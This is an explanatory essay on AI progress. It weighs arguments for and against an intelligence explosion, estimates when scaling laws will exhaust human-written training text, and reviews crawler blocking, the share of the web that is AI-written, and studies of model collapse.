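Bostrom's best-known example uses the first row. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports its results: the first doubling takes 7.5 months, intelligence has multiplied by a thousand by month 17.9, and the infinity point comes at month 18. The following equation reproduces those figures, with time in months:

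dI/dt = aI(1 + I), where a = (ln 2)/18

The 1 inside the brackets is human effort, which stays constant. The I inside the brackets is the AI's effort, which starts equal to human effort and then grows. The I outside the brackets comes from falling recalcitrance.

Bostrom justified that fall by appealing to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposed that computer systems, including software advances, had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. That would mean each unit of improvement had become easier in proportion to the level already reached. But the effort behind Moore's law had not stayed constant.

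### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research effort had grown in several fields and what it had achieved. They define research productivity as:

research productivity = percentage growth rate / effective number of researchers

Research productivity is growth in whatever the research aims to improve, such as crop yield, divided by an estimate of the number of researchers. Growth stands in for new ideas, which nobody can count directly. The estimate is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers that the money could have hired. If a field grows by 5% a year with 1,000 researchers and later needs 2,000 for the same 5%, its research productivity has halved.

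Transistor density grew by about 35% a year for nearly half a century. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for seed yields, and at similar rates for cancer and heart disease. It fell at more than 85% of the companies they sampled.

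These declines could be misleading if each technology runs into diminishing returns but people keep inventing new ones. The paper therefore also looked at the US economy as a whole, and found that since the 1930s research effort had risen 23-fold while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. The measure of effort is rough because it relies on official investment figures, which include music, books and films as well as laboratories. Böing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States in 2020 and got similar results, according to a critical review of the paper on the blog Nintil.

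This counts against Kurzweil's extrapolation. In his equations, doubling computing power always doubles the rate at which knowledge grows, and extra spending makes growth accelerate, but in the chip industry an 18-fold increase in effort only kept growth steady. To maintain the trend, the number of researchers has to grow by 6.8% a year, doubling about every ten years, and a limited human population can't sustain that growth indefinitely.

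### If the researchers can multiply

The same figures are much less damaging to the idea of an intelligence explosion. They show that each doubling of chip density took about 14% more researchers than the one before. Solomonoff supposed that computers could do the research, and that each doubling of density would also double the number of artificial researchers. The workforce would then double each time, while the number of researchers needed would rise by only 14%, so each doubling would take about 57% as long as the last. If the first took 24 months, the next three would take about 14, 8 and 4.5 months, and the infinite series of doublings would end after 56 months.

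This calculation describes an imaginary chip industry. In a real one, denser chips don't add researchers until someone manufactures and buys them, and each new generation needs factories that take years to build. But the calculation shows that falling research productivity doesn't rule out runaway progress unless the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the supply of researchers.

In the economy as a whole, new ideas probably get harder to find faster than productivity grows. US productivity has probably risen less than fivefold since the 1930s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, so each doubling of the economy's productivity made further growth at least five times harder. Doubling the number of researchers each time would fall far short of offsetting that. Measurement is needed to tell whether AI research resembles the chip industry or the wider economy, and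 economists have since tried to estimate the returns for AI software.

Thorstad concludes from the chip figures that improving hardware became more recalcitrant. That is true if recalcitrance means the effort needed for a given percentage improvement, but Bostrom defined it as the effort needed for one more unit. Density rose about three-million-fold while effort rose 18-fold, so the effort per additional unit fell enormously, though not quite as fast as Bostrom assumed. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a related complaint about the original paper. It finds nothing surprising in needing more researchers to go from 32 million to 64 million times the 1970 density than to achieve the first doubling, and it doubts that exponential growth should be the default expectation.

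Thorstad's stronger objection to Bostrom's use of Moore's law is that transistor density isn't intelligence. A chip with a million times as many transistors doesn't make a computer a million times better at designing AI.

### One task that machines cannot do

Even an unlimited supply of artificial researchers might achieve little if some essential part of the work still needs people. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model research as a large set of tasks, all of them necessary. If Xᵢ is the amount of work done on task i, total research output is:

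output = [average of Xᵢᵖ]^(1/p), with p less than 0

A negative p means extra work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another. The paper calls this a "weak link" formula because the tasks that get the least work largely determine the result.

If p is −1 and machines do 90% of the tasks a thousand times faster than people did, output rises to 1/(0.9/1000 + 0.1), or about 9.9 times its old level. Infinitely fast machines would raise it only to 10 times, the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law. But the human researchers can now all move to the remaining tenth of the tasks and give it ten times as much work, which raises the ceiling to 100. If tasks could replace one another more easily, with p close to 0, the same thousandfold speedup would multiply output by about 500, and faster machines would keep raising it without limit.

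Partial automation can greatly speed up research without causing an explosion. In a model where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, a fixed number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and effective research effort grows exponentially. This raises long-run economic growth to a higher but steady rate.

Full automation removes the human limit. In the simplest version, technology A then follows:

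dA/dt = A^(1 + φ)

If φ is greater than 0, growth is hyperbolic. If φ is less than 0, the percentage growth rate falls as technology advances, even though machines do all the research. Aghion and colleagues discuss two reasons why φ might be negative. People have to learn more and more to reach the frontier of a field, though AI might escape this burden because it can absorb far more knowledge. Researchers may also have found the easiest ideas already, and a more capable researcher would not increase the number of ideas there are to find.

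Physical limits can be weak links too. Machine computation is about 10¹¹ times faster than during the Second World War, but economic growth hasn't accelerated, partly because other essential technologies, such as power plants, have improved much more slowly. Jones makes the same point about desktop computers in *AI and Our Economic Future*, noting that people have 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. He still thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate economic growth, with weak links slowing the acceleration. Coey (2025) warns against reading too much into economy-wide totals, since many industries can change radically while overall growth stays slow.

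These economic examples mostly concern what happens after AI is very capable. The weak links that matter for an explosion in AI itself are the things AI research needs but AI researchers can't make quickly. Good training data may be one of them, if nothing can replace it.

### Nordhaus looks for a singularity in the statistics

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, looked in US economic data for early signs of an explosion. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital" (such as computers and software), which keeps getting more productive.

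Whether growth accelerates depends on how easily information capital can replace labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is below 1, labour remains the bottleneck and better computers eventually stop mattering. When it is above 1, businesses shift towards information capital, which produces more information capital, and growth accelerates. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10% a year, growth rises sharply after about 70 years.

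Nordhaus derived six tests from the model:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerating | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive, but about a century away |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Positive, but more than a century away |
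| Hidden productivity gains showing up outside information technology | Negative |

Only two of the six indicators were positive, and both were weak. Capital's share of income, for example, had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate, it would not reach 80%, the level at which growth in the simulation becomes dramatic, until about 2100. The number of indicators varies between versions of the paper, and Futurism reported that two of seven were positive.

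The results are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way by about 2015, when most of the data end. They are much weaker evidence about the future, because the data predate modern language models and a century-long extrapolation assumes that nothing new happens. The model also leaves out the feedback that Good described. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias about an earlier draft, Hanson notes that growth accelerates in the model even though the rate of innovation never changes. AI that did research would change that rate. Hanson praises the model for making testable predictions, but says it is far from the only possible model of a singularity and invites others to find one that fits the data better.

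### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against the claim that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that supporters expect after that and thinks such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence.

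He points out that rapid growth often ends. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population. The curve matched past data well and reached infinity in 2026, but the growth rate later fell, and demographers now expect population to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad expects AI progress to slow for several reasons that economists had already raised. Ideas get harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks slow any process with parts that nobody can speed up. Chips run into physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

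He also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, and found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence follows the same pattern, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

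Thorstad also thinks supporters have given little evidence for sustained acceleration. Chalmers had proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He argued that a fairly small difference between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

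The best reply is to accept most of this evidence but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. Thorstad describes diminishing research productivity as a fall in what a fixed amount of research achieves. But in an intelligence explosion the amount of research would grow very quickly, and the chip figures show that growth in the number of researchers can outpace a steady rise in difficulty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its forecast on AI research effort, and a century of technological progress in a few years would not require machines a thousand times more intelligent than people. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may be little threat to research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. Most of his arguments are consistent with AI progress accelerating sharply, passing human ability and then levelling off.

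Thorstad's comparison of computing power with performance also depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Neither Elo nor odds is obviously the right measure of intelligence, which is a problem for Bostrom's equation as much as for Thorstad's objection. The feedback loop depends on how much useful research a system can do, which people can measure without agreeing on a unit of intelligence.

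Adding researchers is a weaker answer to bottlenecks, because even a million more would add little if they were all waiting for the same experiment or missing data. Bostrom counted data among the reasons to expect rapid progress, suggesting that an AI trained on a small collection of text might improve greatly by learning from something as large as the Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that humanity already has that library, and that its contents have helped people only to a limited extent. This probably underestimates the gain, since no human can read more than a tiny part of the library, and language models have learned a great deal from text on that scale. But a developer can move from a small collection to nearly all available text only once, and further gains then have to come from new text or better use of the old.

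## How much human text there is to train on

Whether developers will run short of text depends on how much text a better model needs and how much exists. Researchers produced usable estimates of the need between 2020 and 2022, and of the supply between 2022 and 2024. Comparing these estimates gives a rough date when a single training run would use all the good public text.

### Two scaling laws

Developers track pretraining with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from a model's parameters, training tokens and compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss follows a power law in each of the three, so every tenfold increase cuts loss by the same percentage. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

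Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger models learn more from each token, so they recommended spending extra compute mostly on a bigger model and training it on "a relatively modest amount of data". With ten times the compute, their rule made the model 5.5 times larger but the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Under this rule, running out of text was a remote worry, because a hundredfold increase in compute required only about three times as much text.

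Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a very different answer. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data, which a bigger model does not reduce. Since α and β turned out to be similar, the best use of extra compute is to increase parameters and tokens at about the same rate.

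Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and the final steps at a low rate noticeably improve the model. The 2020 experiments used the same schedule for every run, so shorter runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. This distorted the comparison between adding data and adding parameters. Many of the 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, which made extrapolation riskier.

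To test their result, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and also did better on most other tests. This is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its data, though it compares only two large models. The fitted curve also bent slightly at high compute, which suggests that the largest models might need even more text than the rule implies.

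### The text one training run needs

Chinchilla had 20 training tokens for every parameter, and developers adopted that ratio as a rule of thumb. A second approximation links it to compute. Training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter per token:

C = 6ND

Substituting N = D/20 gives C = 0.3D², or:

D = √(C/0.3)

The data needed grows with the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute requires 10 times the data. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 850 times the compute of Chinchilla, requires about 41 trillion tokens and produces a model with about 2 trillion parameters.

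This calculation assumes that all the compute goes into pretraining, that all the tokens are text, and that the model uses every parameter on every token. The last assumption is false for many recent models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The calculation also assumes that a ratio measured on models with at most 70 billion parameters still holds for one with 2 trillion.

Developers often have good reason to ignore the ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter minimizes training loss only for a fixed training budget. Running a model after training also costs money, and smaller models cost less to run. Many developers therefore "overtrain", training a smaller model on more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta's Llama 3 70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per parameter. For a given amount of compute, a ratio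 ten times higher requires about 3.2 (√10) times as much text.

### Epoch's estimates of the supply

The research organization Epoch AI produced the best-known estimates of how much text exists. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, with median dates in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They assumed no major gains in data efficiency and no change in trends, and called these assumptions unrealistic. They estimated about a 20% chance that a shortage of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

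Epoch later replaced those dates. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the "effective stock" of human-written public text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that a single model's training data would be as large as the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. Epoch was still publishing these figures in May 2026.

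The method is in the full paper, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised in 2024). It has four steps:

1. Count the pages. If a word appears on 1% of web pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, Google's index must hold about 250 billion pages. Repeating this kind of calculation with 100 words gave a median of 250 billion, though the true number could be as high as 1,200 billion.
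2. Convert pages to tokens. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the median comes to 510 trillion tokens.
3. Remove poor text. In earlier experiments, models did best when developers threw away most of the raw web, so Villalobos and colleagues counted 10% to 40% of it as usable.
4. Allow for repetition. Developers can train on the same text several times, which the paper treats as multiplying the stock by three to five.

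The third step is probably the weakest, because there is no agreed measure of quality. Villalobos and colleagues defined better data as data that produces a better model at a similar dataset size. The count also excludes AI-written text, which is a growing share of the web.

The projected dates moved later because two experimental findings raised the estimate of usable text. In 2022 Epoch had assumed that about half of any good dataset had to be books, scientific papers and other curated writing, which limited the high-quality stock to about 10 trillion tokens. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. The finding that models can learn from repeated text raised it by a further factor of two to five. The forecast that text would run out by 2024 was therefore wrong mainly because Epoch misjudged which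 text was usable. The current estimate could be too high or too low for the same reason.

People have also written a great deal that is not public. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Using all of it would delay the exhaustion of training text by only about a year and a half. It would also seriously violate users' privacy, and no single developer has access to all the platforms. Paying people to write more would be no easier. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

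### When demand meets supply

For 300 trillion tokens, the formula C = 0.3D² gives 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the size of a compute-optimal run that would use the effective stock once. This is 54 times the compute of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run. If the compute in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, the larger run would come about 2.5 years after the smaller one.

To turn that into a calendar date, we need a date for the smaller run. Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which both appeared in 2023. Fivefold annual growth from the end of that year reaches 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP around the middle of 2025 and 2.7 × 10²⁸ around the end of 2027. Epoch's own median is 2028, at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which corresponds to the full paper's slightly larger stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

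Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Assumption changed | Compute at exhaustion (FLOP) | Years after a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 |
| Stock is 100 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 |
| Stock is 1,000 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁹ | 4.0 |
| Models train on five times as many tokens per parameter | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 |
| Compute grows threefold a year | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 3.6 |

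The stock of human text is very uncertain, but even a tenfold difference would move the date it runs out by less than three years, because the text needed for training more than doubles every year if compute grows fivefold a year. Epoch expects the web to grow by at most 10% a year, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes its growth as roughly linear. New writing will therefore do little to postpone the date.

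Under the formula, the amount of text needed depends on training compute, so an intelligence explosion in which AI researchers found better algorithms while training compute stayed the same would need no additional text. But raising compute a hundredfold from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 408 trillion tokens, more than Epoch's central estimate of the available human text.

After using all the available text, a developer could still make progress by training larger models on the same dataset. This would shrink the second term in the loss formula but leave the data penalty in place. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that it could bring gains equivalent to at most about a hundredfold increase in compute before performance levelled off. The gains would get smaller along the way, and the larger models would cost more to run.

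### Reading the same text again

Epoch's figure for repetition relies on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on limited amounts of text. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on four passes through 44 billion tokens, and an otherwise identical model on one pass through 178 billion unique tokens. The model trained on repeated text had a loss only 0.5% higher.

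More passes brought less and less benefit. The paper describes this with a formula in which U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful:

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

By this formula, four passes are worth about 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes about 10.5 times, and unlimited passes no more than 16 times. Most developers would stop well short of that limit because every pass uses as much compute as the first.

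Training on the same text four times allows a run with four times as many tokens. Because compute rises with the square of tokens, that run uses 16 times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, this delays the date when the text runs out by about 1.7 years. Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes this gain. Assuming a factor of four, it represents about 75 trillion different tokens, which a developer who never repeated text would exhaust only about nine months after a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

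Later experiments suggest that larger models overfit faster on repeated data, meaning that they memorize the training text and predict new text less well. Beyond some point, another pass through the data makes the model worse. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. In its experiments, stronger weight decay, which stops individual parameters from growing too large, reduced overfitting by about 70%, so developers may be able to repeat text more often than the standard settings allow.

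Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the penalty more precisely. In their main experiments, the extra loss rose almost in proportion to this quantity:

z = (R − 1)N/U

R counts all passes, including the first, and U/N is the number of unique tokens per parameter. A second pass over the same text was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. At 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens lost half their value, on average, after about five and a half passes.

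This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about large models. If a developer makes four passes and keeps the total at 20 tokens per parameter, then U/N is 5 and z is 0.6, whatever the model's size. Four passes should then harm a large model no more than a small one. But when Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same fixed body of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A developer who had already used all the world's good text would also have a fixed body of text, so each larger model would have fewer different tokens per parameter.

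The evidence also comes from much smaller models. A compute-optimal model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters, more than 1,700 times as many as the largest model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained. Four passes over the data may work just as well at that size, but nobody has published a comparable test.

### Websites that refuse crawlers

Epoch's count includes text whose owners do not want AI companies to use it. Developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. A website's owner can list unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt, but developers can let their crawlers ignore it.

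Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, examined 14,000 web domains behind three public training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The share of tokens from sites that fully blocked at least one major AI or archiving crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest and most actively maintained sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and for news text from those sites, from 3% to nearly 45%. Terms of service restricted pages that held 45% of C4's tokens, including some pages from sites that also blocked crawlers, but most crawlers ignore such terms.

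Blocking has continued since. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites in August and September 2025. About 11% of these sites, and a quarter of the top thousand, fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler. Newer restrictions apply to AI agents, which visit pages on a user's behalf. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that one large network now blocks them by default on pages of new domains that carry advertising.

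These restrictions have little effect on the exhaustion date. If developers lost 7% of the stock, the date in the calculation above would come about a month earlier. Losing a third would bring it forward by six months, and losing 45% by nine months. These percentages come from three public datasets and may not match the restricted share of all usable text, but the square-root rule would still keep the effect modest. Blocking a crawler also doesn't remove the copies that companies already hold.

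The effect on quality could be larger. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55% of news outlets rated highly for factual accuracy blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with about 4% of those with low ratings. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a large public dataset, the share of tokens from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. But the share of FineWeb text that an automatic grader scored as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. So far, the restrictions seem to have made good journalism scarcer in open datasets without making the rest of the web worse for training.

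Some publishers block AI crawlers but sell access to particular companies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde among the papers that admit OpenAI's crawlers while excluding others, and attribute such exceptions to licensing agreements. Licences give the companies that can afford them better data than their competitors, but they mostly restore access to text that Epoch had already counted. Other companies may ignore a publisher's refusal. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts Cloudflare's finding in August 2025 that the search company Perplexity had used undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that blocked its declared one. Academic researchers and archives that obey the rules may therefore lose more than the companies publishers meant to block.

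### "Peak data"

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that the field had reached "peak data". He compared training data to a fossil fuel, because there is only one internet, and predicted that pretraining in its current form would end. He expected developers to turn to other methods, including AI agents and synthetic data.

This was premature as a claim about the amount of text. The largest dataset that Villalobos and colleagues list from a named developer in 2024 is Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, about a fifth of the 75 trillion different tokens that Epoch's central estimate implies. Companies such as OpenAI and Google do not publish the size of their datasets, so one of them may have used much more by then. Particular kinds of text may also have run short sooner. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* describes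 good code, mathematics, medical writing and languages other than English as acutely scarce.

His prediction about methods has held up better. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, disappointed many people in February 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Each earlier GPT release had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, but GPT-5, released that summer, was not. willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* attributes continued progress to reinforcement learning, which needed a different kind of data that developers had not yet used up.

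The shift is what Sutskever predicted, but none of this proves that a shortage of text caused it. A company would also make this shift if it had found a better use for its compute. A very large model is expensive to run even when its developer has plenty of data, and reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve coding. If text had been the only constraint, developers could have made more passes through it or bought more licences before giving up on larger models.

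## AI-written text on the web and model collapse

Villalobos and colleagues left AI-written text out of their estimate of the data stock, but developers' crawlers still collect it. Whether it could make new models worse than old ones depends on how much of the web is AI-written and how training on a mix of human and AI text affects a model.

### How much of the web AI has written

A 2022 Europol report estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Later counts of web pages all found lower shares, but these range from a tenth to nearly three quarters because the counts measure different things.

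Two of the best-known counts from 2025 came from Ahrefs and Graphite, companies that sell web-marketing services. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) reported that Ahrefs's detector found some AI text on 74.2% of new pages but classed only 2.5% as entirely AI-written. The article gives no error rates for the detector, which Ahrefs was about to release to its customers. Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* counted an article as AI-generated if a detector attributed more than half of it to AI. By that standard, AI articles overtook human ones among new English-language articles in November 2024. Graphite replaced that count in 2026 with *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which averages three detectors and finds an AI share close to half since early 2025.

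Independent researchers have since made three broader counts. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled new pages from the Internet Archive. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center essay, sampled old and new pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive but covered every language and corrected for the detectors' mistakes.

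| Study | Sample | Detector and errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 900,000 new English pages, April 2025 | Ahrefs' own, no error rates given | 74.2% contain some AI text |
| Graphite, first count | 43,000 English articles dated 2020 to May 2025 | Surfer: 4.2% false positives, 0.6% false negatives | About half of new articles mostly AI |
| Graphite, second count | 55,400 English articles dated 2020 to March 2026 | Three detectors: 1.4% to 1.8% false positives, 0.1% to 2% false negatives | 49.9% of new articles mostly AI in early 2026 |
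| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3: no errors in their own tests on texts over 50 words | About 35% of new pages AI-generated or AI-assisted |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, 2021 to July 2026 | Open Pangram: flags about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT | 10% of all pages in July 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, 2019 to August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 24% of all pages in August 2026 |

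Much of the disagreement arises because some studies count only new pages and others count all pages. Most of the web is older than ChatGPT, so AI's share of all pages is much lower than its share of new ones. When Bestvater and colleagues looked only at pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share with signs of AI writing rose from 10% to 35%, the same share Dolezal and colleagues had found for new pages. But Pew Research Center notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those pages are not a random sample.

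Visokay and colleagues put the share for English-only pages at 33%, more than three times Pew's figure for nearly the same month. In their tests, Open Pangram missed roughly a quarter of fully AI-written English text, but correcting Pew's figure for this would raise it only to about 13%. The rest of the gap probably comes from other choices, such as how each team separated the main text from menus and how much AI editing it required before flagging a page. The true share for English pages could therefore be anywhere from about a tenth to a third.

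Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI's share of all web pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Graphite found that AI's share of new articles held steady at 50%. The two findings are compatible because a steady share of new articles can still raise AI's share of the accumulated web, and because Graphite counted only articles.

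AI text is also unevenly spread across the web. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many well-connected sites link to them. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group (which includes hair salons and dog-walking services) and 11.6% in the most connected group. It appeared on about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. A developer who prefers well-connected or institutional sources will therefore collect much less AI text than one who takes pages at random.

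Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the new text is worse. AI pages were more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, with average scores of 0.070 and 0.053, and were about twice as positive in tone. They found no significant rise in factual errors or uniformity of style as AI's share grew. But they had only 33 monthly samples, so they could have missed a modest effect, and anything else that changed steadily over those years would also correlate with the spread of AI. Still, the loss of variety matches what theories of model collapse predict.

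### How repeated sampling loses rare cases

Sampling error alone can cause collapse, even without a neural network. For example, a program could draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that roughly describes adult heights, and fit a new curve to them by calculating their average and their variance, a measure of spread. It would then discard those numbers, draw 100 new ones from the fitted curve, fit another curve to those, and repeat.

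Any set of samples lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true one, so it looks slightly less spread out than the curve that produced it. If each fit divides by the number of samples, n, when calculating the variance, then:

expected variance after t rounds = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ × original variance

With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% a round, to about 37% of the original after 100 rounds. A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average, and half of all runs end below about 13%. The centre of the curve also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of an original standard deviation.

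Rare cases disappear first. About 32% of the original measurements lay more than one standard deviation from the average, and 0.27% lay more than three. If the curve keeps its centre but only 37% of its variance, those shares fall to about 10% and 0.00007%, making the moderately unusual values about three times rarer and the extreme ones about 3,800 times rarer.

Facts can be lost in the same way. Suppose one document in a hundred mentions an obscure battle. A random sample of 100 documents will miss the battle about 37% of the time. When it does, a model trained only on that sample cannot recover the missing fact.

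Dividing by n − 1 removes the 1% bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but a typical run still loses almost two thirds of its variance in 100 rounds. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that even with this correction the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1.

Larger samples slow the process. With a million samples, the loss is 0.0001% a round, so sampling error would do little harm to anything that appears often in a frontier training set. A bias towards typical output is a bigger risk because extra samples do not reduce it. If the program threw away every value more than two standard deviations from the average, the variance would fall by about 23% a round, leaving about 8% of the original after ten rounds. Language models can have a similar bias because developers often set them to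 favour probable words.

### Models trained on their own output

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a pretrained language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then had the model generate the next 64 tokens after every 64-token block in the collection, which produced an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on that collection and repeated the process up to generation 9.

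The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles cut it from 115 to 34. In five runs that kept none of those articles for later generations, the paper reports a performance loss of 20 to 28 points. The later models still learned some of the task, but their writing became strange. Given a passage about medieval church towers, generation 9 produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

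Another set of runs mixed a random 10% of the original articles into every generation, and performance fell only slightly. These runs also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the real text may not account for all of the improvement.

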